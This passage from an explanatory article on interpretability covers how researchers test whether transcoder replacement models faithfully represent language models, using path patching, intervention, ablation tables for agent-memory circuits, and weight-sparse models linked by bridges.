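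Tests like this need access to the internals of both models, and the number of candidates grows quickly. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 alone have 10,368 possible pairs of heads, without counting groups of heads. Engineers could make the test part of training by penalising a student whenever a replacement affects it differently from its teacher. They would then have to evaluate the student with replacements it hadn't trained on.

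The path-patching test in *Circuit Distillation* is a weaker version of this. It makes the same kind of change in both models and compares how much each head matters, but it doesn't check whether corresponding changes lead to the same answers.

### Outputs can't certify a replacement model

The philosopher Kristina Šekrst argued in 2026 that a behavioural test supports only conclusions that behaviour can distinguish. Šekrst and Geld apply this to the cross-layer transcoder, the type of replacement model used in the Dallas and Texas experiment. If researchers call a transcoder faithful because its outputs match the original model's, then two mechanisms with the same outputs on every test count as equally faithful, even if the transcoder's readable parts correspond to nothing in the original. Šekrst and Geld compare this to research on model organisms, where biologists study one species in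 place of another and assume the two are similar enough.

Researchers who test replacement models by intervention have a good reply. In the Dallas experiment, they used the transcoder to find the feature for Texas, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, predictions based on it would probably have failed when tested on the original.

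Šekrst and Geld accept that this makes the check partly independent of the transcoder, but they think it only reduces the problem, because the features still belong to the transcoder. For example, one "Texas" feature might combine several signals that the original model handles separately. Replacing them all at once could still produce "Sacramento", and the experiment would not reveal the separate signals. They also note that analysing each prompt this way takes a great deal of human work.

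Intervention can also reveal problems that comparing outputs would miss. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how Qwen-3 models handle an agent's memory. The models had to extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, change or delete a stored fact, and answer questions from memory. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model's top-1 agreement with the original was 98.7%.

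The researchers traced a circuit for each of the three steps. They ablated the ten most important features in each circuit and, for comparison, random features from the same layers. The table shows how much more the probability of the model's answer changed when they ablated the circuit's features.

| Step | 0.6B model (points) | 4B model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | 0.4 | 69.7 |
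| Deciding what to do with them | 25.9 | 41.7 |
| Answering questions | 1.2 | 37.4 |

In the smallest model, the effects for extracting facts and answering questions were too small to distinguish from zero. High agreement in outputs therefore didn't guarantee that the traced circuits controlled the answers.

The transcoders may still have been faithful, because the small model may spread these steps over more than ten features, as larger models seem to do. In the 8-billion-parameter model, ablating 100 features instead of 10 raised the effect for extracting facts from 22.4 to 35.8 points. The method also holds attention patterns fixed and traces only the path through the MLPs, so it could miss computation in the attention heads.

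### Readable models and bridges

Researchers can also build a model to be readable from the start, as Korznikov and colleagues did by limiting the number of active neurons. To test how readable the neurons were, they had a language model describe a neuron from examples and then use the description to predict which other passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for their sparse model and 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well. But they estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well.

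In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections and the circuits for simple tasks were small enough to read. A circuit in such a model explains how that model does a task, but an ordinary dense model may do the same task differently.

Researchers trained maps, called bridges, that translate the internal activity of the dense original into that of its readable sparse copy, and back, at each layer. Someone can then change a unit in the sparse copy, translate the change through the bridge, and check whether the dense model's answer changes as expected from the sparse circuit.

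Gao and colleagues described their results with bridges as preliminary. Weight-sparse models take a lot of compute to train, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult. The bridge is a trained map, so it might do part of the computation itself. Even if the dense model responds as predicted, it may normally use other routes to its answer as well, so researchers would also have to ablate the proposed route and see how much of the behaviour remains.
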